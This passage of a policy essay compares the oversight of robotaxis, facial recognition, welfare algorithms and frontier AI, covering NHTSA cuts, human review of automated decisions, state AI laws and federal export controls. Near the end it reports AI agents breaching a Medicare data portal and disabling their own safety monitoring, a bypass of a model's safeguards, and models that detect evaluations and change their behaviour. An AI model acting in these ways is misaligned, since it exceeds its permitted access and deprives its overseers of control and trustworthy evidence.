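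The change for driver assistance is harder to defend, since a car that needs a tow has often had a serious crash. NHTSA requires more reports about robotaxis because they have no human driver to take over. But in March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot issue rules, reported on two fatal crashes in which drivers relied too heavily on driver assistance. It recommended that NHTSA regulate these systems, and NHTSA had not responded by late June, according to the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Global Tech (2026).

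NHTSA estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on crash reports, 39% less than the 31,319 hours under the earlier approval. Some of the drop comes from removing duplicate reports and from better estimates, so less information is lost than the drop suggests. The agency still expects companies to report about 9,100 crashes a year.

NHTSA declined requests from several groups to collect each fleet's total mileage, saying the order exists to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. It also declined to require independent checks of what companies report. Consumer Reports, which had campaigned to keep the programme, complained that the 2025 changes did not do enough about companies that report too few crashes.

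The order expires in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it. The agency plans to make it a permanent regulation, which a later administration could not change without consulting the public.

### Fewer staff and more to watch

NHTSA had 554 active employees in January 2026, down 30% from a peak of 790 in 2024, according to figures cited in the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). The law firm Foley & Lardner attributes the staff losses in 2025 to buyouts, retirements and the dismissal of recently hired staff. The administration requested 6.8% less for the agency in 2026 than it received in 2025, and Congress approved $23 million less than the request.

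Waymo's fleet grew almost sixfold over roughly the same period, so the number of Waymo cars for each NHTSA employee rose about eightfold, from 0.9 to 7.2. The work grew far less than that, because the cars run much the same software and a single investigation can cover them all. Most of the agency's work also concerns ordinary cars. But more Waymo cars on more kinds of road still mean more crash reports, and the agency has fewer people to read them.

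The agency was struggling before these cuts. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NHTSA had completed only six of 22 rules Congress ordered between 2012 and 2015. Officials and outside experts blamed changing priorities, the difficulty of the subjects and a lack of resources. Insurance Journal's *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes* (2023) describes investigators who felt overwhelmed by correspondence and relied on ageing databases. NHTSA wanted 26 more investigators.

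Even so, some enforcement continues. Foley & Lardner counted more than 30 investigations that NHTSA opened or upgraded after January 2025. In May 2026 the agency began investigating Avride, a robotaxi developer operating in Texas, after reviewing its crash reports and footage of several incidents. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* lists 16 crashes, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August to correct software that could change lanes without giving way.

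In September NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai, which develops the driver-assistance software openpilot. Five crashes into stopped vehicles had killed three people and injured 11, as Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*.

The Avride case is good evidence that the reporting order still works, since NHTSA used it to find a fault and obtained a correction within four months. The number of new investigations is weaker evidence of the agency's capacity, because opening a case takes far less work than finishing it. Slow investigations were already the main complaint in 2023.

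### Brake pedals and other outdated rules

On 26 June 2026, NHTSA proposed to stop requiring a brake pedal or hand brake in vehicles that no human will ever drive. It would still require these vehicles to stop within the same distance. NHTSA has made similar proposals about windscreen wipers and the display that shows which gear a car is in. The change to the braking rule would help Tesla, which wants to deploy its Cybercab without traditional controls.

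Removing an outdated rule does not weaken oversight if the overseer can still find and correct the same dangers. By that test, the 14 rules NHTSA issued on 3 June were harmless, because they only deleted text that newer standards had already replaced. The brake pedal requirement is a less clear case.

American manufacturers certify their own cars, so a vehicle that meets the federal standards needs no federal approval. A vehicle without a pedal does not meet them, so its maker must ask for an exemption. To sell rides in it, the company generally has to convince NHTSA that an exemption is in the public interest and that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies. The public can comment, and the exemption covers a limited number of vehicles for a limited time. The pedal requirement, written for human drivers, has therefore given NHTSA a chance, probably by accident, to examine a new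 robotaxi before it carries paying passengers.

Zoox, whose vehicles have no manual controls, applied for such an exemption in September 2025. NHTSA received more than 100 comments, including support from disability groups and criticism from unions, and had not decided by late June. The agency expects that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once it has finished changing its standards. Companies could then launch similar vehicles without this review. Waymo never needed an exemption because its cars kept their steering wheels and pedals, which shows how arbitrary the review was. Removing the review would still be a loss unless something better replaced it.

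Meanwhile, exemptions have become easier to get. In April 2025 the department opened a separate exemption programme to vehicles built in the United States, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains, and Zoox was the first American company to benefit. The programme does not let companies charge for rides. The same loosening has happened with driverless trucks. In 2024 the federal truck regulator refused to exempt the developer Aurora from rules on roadside warning lights. It granted a temporary waiver in January 2026, then opened it to other companies and extended it to July. Aurora has asked to be excused from the rules for five years.

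NHTSA has also given carmakers more time to comply with ordinary safety rules. It moved the deadlines for new seat belt warnings from September 2026 and September 2027 to September 2028. In *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA announced a similar delay for brakes that operate when a driver fails to react. In the survey of drivers that Kothari describes, 78% wanted carmakers to prioritize improving safety systems, so the delays were not a response to public demand.

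| Change | Was the rule outdated? | What oversight loses |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting superseded text | Yes | Nothing |
| Dropping the brake pedal requirement | Yes, for cars without drivers | A review before commercial launch |
| $1,000 threshold for some robotaxi crashes | Partly | Signs of minor but repeated faults |
| No reports of driver-assistance crashes that only led to a tow | No | Information about some serious crashes |
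| Later deadlines for braking and seat belt rules | No | Up to two years of protection |
| Fewer staff | Not applicable | Capacity to use every other power |

### New rules for how the cars behave

No federal standard tests how well a driverless car drives. The existing braking standard, for example, tests whether a car can stop, but not whether its software will stop it for a school bus. In July 2026 NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency was developing tests of "behavioral competencies" and hoped to complete the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal.

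A good behaviour standard would be far more useful than the brake pedal review, because it would apply to every company and test the software itself. But in July the law firm Sidley found no proposed rule "pending or imminent". NHTSA's record suggests that writing one could take years. By December 2024 the agency had completed 38 of the 57 rules that Congress had ordered in laws passed since 2012, and it now has fewer people to write rules.

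In June NHTSA also withdrew AV STEP, a proposed programme for evaluating self-driving vehicles and making companies more open about them. The loss to oversight was limited, because the programme would have been voluntary and companies had indicated that few of them would join.

Overall, federal oversight of self-driving cars was weaker in late 2026 than two years earlier. NHTSA kept and used its legal power to investigate defects and obtain recalls, but it had far fewer staff and less information about driver assistance. It was also removing an early check on new vehicles before it had written the replacement. The behaviour standard could reverse this judgement, especially if NHTSA adopts it before cars without pedals become common. States such as California still decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, so weaker federal oversight matters most in states that require little of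 companies.

### Whether human reviewers correct the computer

Many automated systems, including those that look for benefit fraud in Michigan and Britain, rely on a human reviewer as the last safeguard. This safeguard works only if the reviewer notices the system's mistakes.

In some workplaces, human reviewers hardly have a chance to check automated decisions. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In Poland, job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into groups that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) and later accounts of the system.

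A low rate of changes by reviewers is suspicious but does not prove that review has failed, because the system may usually be right. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, 500 of them wrong, and reviewers approve 98% and change the other 200. If they change only wrong decisions, 300 errors remain. If they choose the 200 at random, the approval rate is the same, but they correct only about ten wrong decisions and wrongly change about 190 correct ones.

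The London police trials of live facial recognition allow a better test, because officers checked people's identities after stopping them. Fussey and Murray (2019), researchers at the University of Essex, found that officers rejected 16 of the 42 alerts as not credible. The officers stopped 22 of the other 26 people flagged and found that 14 were not the person on the watchlist. If all 16 rejected alerts were also wrong, officers caught just over half of the 30 known errors before stopping anyone.

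Experiments can measure this more precisely because the researchers know which advice is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with a chatbot's advice. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, even though both groups had been trained to use AI critically. The experiment was small, and it tested doctors rather than officials.

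*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reviewers accept more AI errors when correcting them takes extra work. In the experiment, 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in an image-labelling task. Those who had to correct each error they reported accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to report it. An official who must justify every disagreement in writing has the same reason to agree. Participants who were sceptical of AI found more errors, so a public that distrusts AI may supply better reviewers.

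Reviewers may also fail to notice unfairness that appears only across many cases. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested 1,400 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants were as likely to follow recommendations from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair.

Human review can work, though. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault gave child welfare staff wrong risk scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when rejecting a score required a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the fault, but they had other information about each family. In an experiment in a Wisconsin court, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found that showing a judge an algorithm's recommendations did not make bail decisions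 more accurate, but that the algorithm would have done worse on its own.

Reviewers therefore need independent information, enough time and an easy way to disagree. An agency could test its reviewers by inserting cases with known errors and counting how many they catch, as airports do when they show baggage screeners fake images of weapons. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and argues that many give a false sense of security. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that human review works, and then obtain public approval, before they adopt the software.

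### Whether low consent is to blame

Public distrust of robotaxis explains very little of NHTSA's decline, because the government cut staff across the civil service, including at the agency responsible for nuclear weapons, which has nothing to do with driverless cars. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* describes that agency's workload as its largest since the Cold War, and Newhouse (2026) reports in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* that it has reduced its oversight of nuclear material.

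A general preference for less regulation accounts for many of the other changes. A January 2025 executive order requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for every new regulation. Under that order, the truck regulator stopped requiring drivers to carry the manual for their electronic logbook.

International competition better explains why self-driving cars received special attention. In a report to Congress, NHTSA quotes a congressional committee that urged it to modernise its rules because China and other countries were writing theirs. The committee's statement accompanied a March 2024 spending law, passed before President Trump returned to office, so the argument is not confined to one party.

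Industry influence may also have contributed. Kothari notes that Elon Musk's cost-cutting department dismissed several NHTSA officials while the agency was investigating crashes involving driver assistance. Musk runs Tesla, which sells driver-assistance systems. Peter Simshauser signed NHTSA's 2025 order as the agency's chief counsel, and the 2023 order lists him as general counsel of Motional, a self-driving company that had to report its crashes. These connections justify an investigation but do not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for regulatory capture.

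The lack of public consent could still have affected how oversight weakened. Congress gave NHTSA a broad power to demand information but never voted on this order, so one official's signature was enough to change it. Public opinion may also have discouraged outright repeal. One of the president-elect's transition teams had recommended ending the reporting programme, according to Consumer Reports, but the department kept a reduced version. In a later YouGov poll, most Americans wanted more regulation of driverless cars. Hacker's theory would predict a quiet reduction in those circumstances, but officials may have kept the programme simply because they found the reports useful, as they have said.

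To show that low consent weakened oversight, a researcher would need to find that unpopular technologies lost more oversight than popular ones under the same administration. If NHTSA's staff for automated vehicles had fallen by 45% and its other staff by 25%, for example, low consent would be one possible explanation for the difference. If both groups had shrunk by similar percentages, that would be evidence against low consent as the cause.

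The reporting order is a small test of this kind, and its result counts against a link between public opposition and quieter changes to the rules. Most drivers in the survey Kothari describes liked lane-keeping and adaptive cruise control, which together make up Level 2 driver assistance, but most were afraid of self-driving cars. NHTSA stopped requiring reports of tow-away crashes for driver assistance but kept requiring them for robotaxis. The best evidence for the link would be internal documents showing that officials chose a quieter change because of public opposition.

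## What the cases predict for frontier AI

NHTSA lost inspectors and shortened its reporting order, but there was at least a regulator in place. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, reached the American public without a regulator of its own. More than a billion people worldwide now use AI, and no legislature voted on these models before companies released them.

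### What the public thinks of AI

In late September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and only 8% thought it was too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) answered "too quickly".

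Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in all of them. It also cites a September poll by Quinnipiac University in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, finds that people in Asia and Latin America are more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America are more nervous.

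People can want slower development without wanting a product withdrawn, and many of the 64% presumably use chatbots themselves. That use doesn't amount to consent. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and some of them may have had little choice once their employer adopted it.

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Yet fear of losing ground to China is President Trump's main reason for resisting a slowdown.

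Voters who wanted slower AI development could not easily tell which party to vote for. In the same poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. The gap between the parties was well within the margin of error. Although disapproval was widespread, Smith (2026) observes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main issue in the midterm campaign.

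### Decisions that opponents could reach

The clearest votes on AI in 2026 were about data centres, which hold the computers that train and run AI models. On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which uses CNBC's count, reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

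Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) describes opponents who worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress also sees the anger at data centres as a sign of growing distrust of AI. Comparing these votes with local votes on warehouses or power plants of similar size would help to separate distrust of AI from the local concerns. If towns reject those projects about as often, distrust of AI adds little to the opposition. The results probably overstate opposition nationally, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised.

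Under Beetham's test, a vote like this is an unusually clear refusal of consent, but it applies only to a building. The company can build somewhere else, and the town's residents will still encounter the same chatbot at work and on their phones.

The country's two largest school districts moved to restrict student use of generative AI in September 2026. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). Districts control classrooms and school accounts, but not what children do at home. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots, new research shows* (2026) reports that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or AI companion.

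The districts acted on little evidence. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) describes a Stanford review that found only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. But a school board can lift a ban at its next meeting, so a ban is the sort of easily reversed decision that Collingridge recommended.

Three states have passed laws regulating frontier AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual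 revenue for any company the law covers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

These laws let states inspect developers and punish some failures, but none requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. A New York official might learn within 72 hours that a model had caused serious harm, and then have to look in other laws for the power to stop it.

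### The attempt to override the states

The Trump administration has spent a year trying to limit state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes three main attempts, none of them a statute:

- In December 2025, an executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to contest AI laws passed by the states. Any state whose rules count as "onerous" would also lose access to some federal broadband money.
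- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, sought comments on a policy statement. It would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as invalid to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation.

EPIC argued each time that the administration had no power to preempt state law. It has a strong case against the executive order, because a president cannot repeal a state law. But a legal threat can work before a court rules on it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the state replaced it in May 2026, before any ruling. The new version relies mainly on notices, and EPIC complains that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado's legislators may have had their own doubts about the 2024 act, so the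 lawsuits may not have been decisive.

Congress could preempt the states lawfully. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use and deploy the models. Large developers would have to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable and material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. They could owe up to $1 million for each day they broke the safety requirements.

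The line between development and use is less clear than the draft implies. A state rule against chatbots encouraging self-harm concerns their use, but a developer might have to retrain its model to comply. It could then argue that the rule regulates development.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed the draft bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a split between Democrats who wanted a compromise and those who wanted sweeping rules.

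In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill's requirements would vary with developer size and include independent audits and incident reporting. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in place.

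If a federal law required incident reports within seven days, it would replace California's 15-day deadline whether it set a floor or a ceiling. It would replace New York's 72-hour deadline only if it set a ceiling.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Unfinished bills expire with the current Congress in early January, when Democrats will take control of both chambers. Congress's inaction has protected laws passed by state legislatures, whereas inaction in Minneapolis let robotaxis in without a vote.

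### Federal control without a statute

Federal officials have meanwhile gained considerable control over the release of new models. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a "voluntary framework". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified assessment of how well they can attack and defend computer systems. Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises mandatory licensing.

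The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies weaknesses in the plan: a major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order focuses mainly on cybersecurity and so does little about other concerns, such as job losses.

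Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a much stronger power. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had launched days before. The controls barred every foreign national from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off access worldwide, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

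Anthropic said the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that officials lifted the controls 18 days later, after the company had added more safeguards. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

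On 26 June, OpenAI limited the next major release, its new GPT-5.6 models, to a small group of partners at the government's request, without an order. OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of process to become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Critics from different parts of the political spectrum describe the result as licensing. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours technological progress, also describes it as an involuntary approval regime. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

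Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that had no plausible basis in statute. That may be right, but it offers less protection than it seems to, because export controls do have a statutory basis, even though the statute wasn't written with chatbots in mind. Courts also have no order to review when a company agrees to a request, as OpenAI did.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. It was still refusing to release information in November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The Center for American Progress warns that officials could, for example, secretly approve the Republican National Committee for early access to a new model and refuse the Democrats. Nothing suggests this has happened, but outsiders could not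 easily find out if it did. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and judicial review.

Oversight of frontier AI therefore became stronger in June 2026 without gaining much public consent. Officials can in practice delay or stop a release, which neither San Francisco nor Britain's data protection regulator could do in the earlier cases. But Congress has not voted for this arrangement and the public cannot read its rules, so the overseers, like the systems they oversee, may have too little legitimacy.

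Companies made further voluntary commitments in the White House Accord, signed on 29 September. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors hired under a voluntary commitment have only the access the company grants, unless a law requires more. The Paris Call, which six countries and ten companies signed in November, is looser. Its signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

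### Developers who want to slow down

Some of the pressure for a slower pace comes from within the AI industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported his call.

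In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes letting the government block risky training and placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Like the pauses that IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced in 2020, the delay is a company's own decision, so it does not count as oversight.

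A joint slowdown by several companies could also be illegal. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' statements amounted to an unlawful agreement between competitors. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption to allow safety talks. A law that applied to every developer would largely remove this problem, since the companies would not need to make an agreement.

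### Whether accidents bring suspension

OpenAI's own disclosures provide a test of whether frontier AI follows the pattern of robotaxis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), by mid-October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), most of them from May or June. In June, one of these agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

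The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two more cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

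In California, Cruise lost its driverless permits after concealing a serious injury, and Waymo lost access to freeways after repeated faults. OpenAI has also had repeated faults, as well as a delay of about three months in telling a government. Judged by the robotaxi cases, some restriction on OpenAI would have been unsurprising, although a late report does not prove concealment. Australia's government could plan tougher rules, but OpenAI had never needed an Australian permit that officials could suspend.

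The export controls on Anthropic followed the opposite pattern. Nobody was known to have been hurt, but the government still forced the models offline within days. This suggests that government action depends less on harm than on whether an official who sees a threat has a power they can use. The comparison is imperfect because the Medicare breach did little direct damage and came to light months later. A serious injury in the United States would be a better test.

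The state laws would not have solved Australia's problem, because they require reports to American state authorities. After recent failures to contain AI agents, the managing director for US policy at LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient". She called for mandatory reporting with a power to investigate. That demand is well founded, because without OpenAI's own account, perhaps nobody outside the company would know how many incidents there were.

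### The four cases compared

| | Robotaxis | Police facial recognition | Welfare systems | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single permit to withdraw | Yes, in California | No | No, because the agency ran its own system | No formal permit, but US export controls worked like one |
| Visible victims | Yes, on public streets | Sometimes, after a wrongful stop or arrest | Rarely, until claimants compared their letters | Few so far, and often hard to trace to a model |
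| A local veto | Not in California | Yes, over a city's own police in the US | No | Over data centres and classrooms, but not over models |
| Courts able to act | Yes, though the DMV acted first | Yes, when police rules were too vague | Yes, because the law fixed what each claimant was due | Partly, because few laws set a standard for releasing a model |
| Users who would defend the product | Few, but increasing | No paying customers, though wide public support | Almost none | A great many |

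Frontier AI resembles robotaxis in that a few companies control the product and can switch it off. The DMV suspended Cruise easily, in part because passengers could use Waymo instead. Most people who lost Fable 5 in June could also use another company's chatbot. The government can therefore restrict one developer with little political backlash, but restricting all of them would affect everyone who relies on AI.

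For victims, frontier AI is closer to the welfare systems. A job applicant may never learn that a model helped reject them. Robodebt's victims could eventually point to a law that defined the correct payment, but a rejected applicant usually has no comparable standard for the correct decision. Applicants will therefore often be unable to challenge decisions successfully in the way victims did in Australia and Michigan.

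The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a clearer power to restrict or recall a general-purpose model. If the Commission used that power, Europe would have a control closer to California's permit than anything the United States has.

### What to expect, and when

| Outcome | If | Expect | Sign and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | Opponents keep working through towns and school boards | More local bans, but no state ban on public use of a leading general-purpose model | Local votes on 2 November 2027, and state laws by the end of 2027 |
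| Suspension | Federal officials find a serious security flaw in one company's model | A restriction on that model that lasts weeks | An export order or a limited release, by the end of 2027 |
| Capture | Public attention stays on data centres | Technical standards that ask little of the companies | The internal-control standards due by 31 January 2027 |
| Preemption | Congress passes a law on frontier AI | A floor that leaves stricter state laws in place | The enacted text, by the end of 2027 |
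| Weakened oversight | No serious accident occurs | Few penalties, or a narrower or later law | New York's records on 1 January 2028, and the start of Illinois's audits that year |

The prediction about bans is the safest. Suppose a state has a million voters, and 640,000 of them think AI is developing too fast, but only 1% of those would decide their vote on it. Suppose also that 160,000 people use AI every day, and 5% of them would vote against anyone who took it away. A politician who backed a ban would gain 6,400 votes and lose 8,000, even though a large majority supported the ban.

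A rule that slows the training of future models takes nothing away from today's users, so fewer of them are likely to oppose it. If only 1% of daily users would vote against it, that is 1,600 votes, far fewer than the 6,400. Laws on the pace of development therefore have a better chance than bans, provided enough people care about the issue.

School bans may not last in their present form. American cities added exemptions to some of their facial recognition bans within a few years, and teachers who want to use AI for particular lessons will put similar pressure on school districts. New York City or Los Angeles will probably allow more uses by September 2028. If neither has changed its rules by then, opposition in schools will have lasted longer than Downs's attention cycle would suggest.

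The suspension forecast deserves only moderate confidence because it relies on two episodes within one month, under one president. An accident with identifiable victims would test it differently. If an American company's agent seriously injured several people and the company hid its part, the robotaxi cases suggest that officials would impose a restriction within about a month. If officials did nothing for three months, despite having shown in June 2026 that they could act, the comparison with robotaxis would have failed.

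The forecast about capture is based on Culpepper's theory of quiet politics. Few voters will read standards for internal controls, and the companies know far more than officials about what such controls involve. On 31 January, readers can check whether the government has published the standards and, if so, whether they require anything the six companies weren't already doing. Weak standards alone would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, but drafts showing that companies had removed stricter requirements would be much better evidence.

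Congress may well pass nothing by the end of 2027, because a Democratic Congress would have to agree with a Republican president who wants a light national standard. Democrats will control both chambers, and the bill's leading Democratic sponsor now wants a federal minimum that states can exceed. A federal law that bars stricter state rules therefore looks unlikely, unless Democrats accept it in exchange for something they want more. If they did, the clearest loss would be the end of Illinois's audits.

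The forecast of weakened oversight is based on what happened at NHTSA and in Colorado. New York's first year could end without penalties because oversight is weak, or for a good reason, such as companies obeying the law. The number of incident reports would help show which. If companies disclosed many incidents on their own websites but New York received hardly any reports, the state would probably be missing incidents, or the legal definition of an incident would be too narrow.

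Wlezien's thermostat offers one more test. If the state laws and the Accord satisfy the public, fewer people should say that AI is developing too fast. The AP-NORC poll has a margin of error of 2.9 points, and a second poll of the same size would have about the same. A difference between the two needs to exceed roughly

√(2.9² + 2.9²) ≈ 4.1 points

before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A result of 59% or lower in September 2027 would fit the thermostat, though people might also have changed their minds because AI had become more useful to them. If the figure stayed near 64% or rose, visible new rules would not have reduced the demand for more.

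### Differences that could break the comparison

A police force can ban facial recognition and keep its other software, but a single frontier model may write letters, diagnose rashes and search for flaws in a bank's computers. A regulator that stopped the model because of its hacking ability would also stop the letters and the medical advice. Targeted restrictions are therefore more attractive than bans, but inspection is harder because nobody can test every use. Rost adds that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. Wisconsin's judges could in principle have understood the COMPAS sentencing program if its developer had disclosed how it worked. Rost argues that even full access to a frontier model's internal numbers and training records would not provide the same understanding.

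The federal government wants frontier models for national defence, whereas robotaxi regulators don't depend on Waymo for that. Three days after the June order, the president issued a memorandum on making the models widely available to national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. Security concerns can produce very fast action, as they did in Anthropic's case, but they also justify secrecy and make the government a customer of the companies it oversees. The Center for American Progress notes that the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since February, partly over the department's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". The government might go easy on a supplier it needs or punish one it dislikes, and the earlier cases offer little evidence about either.

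Frontier AI has few developers, and a regulator can watch a handful of companies more easily than thousands of police forces or welfare offices. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say they want to regulate only that handful. But Mancur Olson's theory implies that small groups also organise more easily than large ones, so six companies can agree on what they want from a technical standard before a hundred million users know it exists.

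**Downloadable models.** The DMV could take Cruise's cars off the road because Cruise controlled them all. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed ones in early December. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

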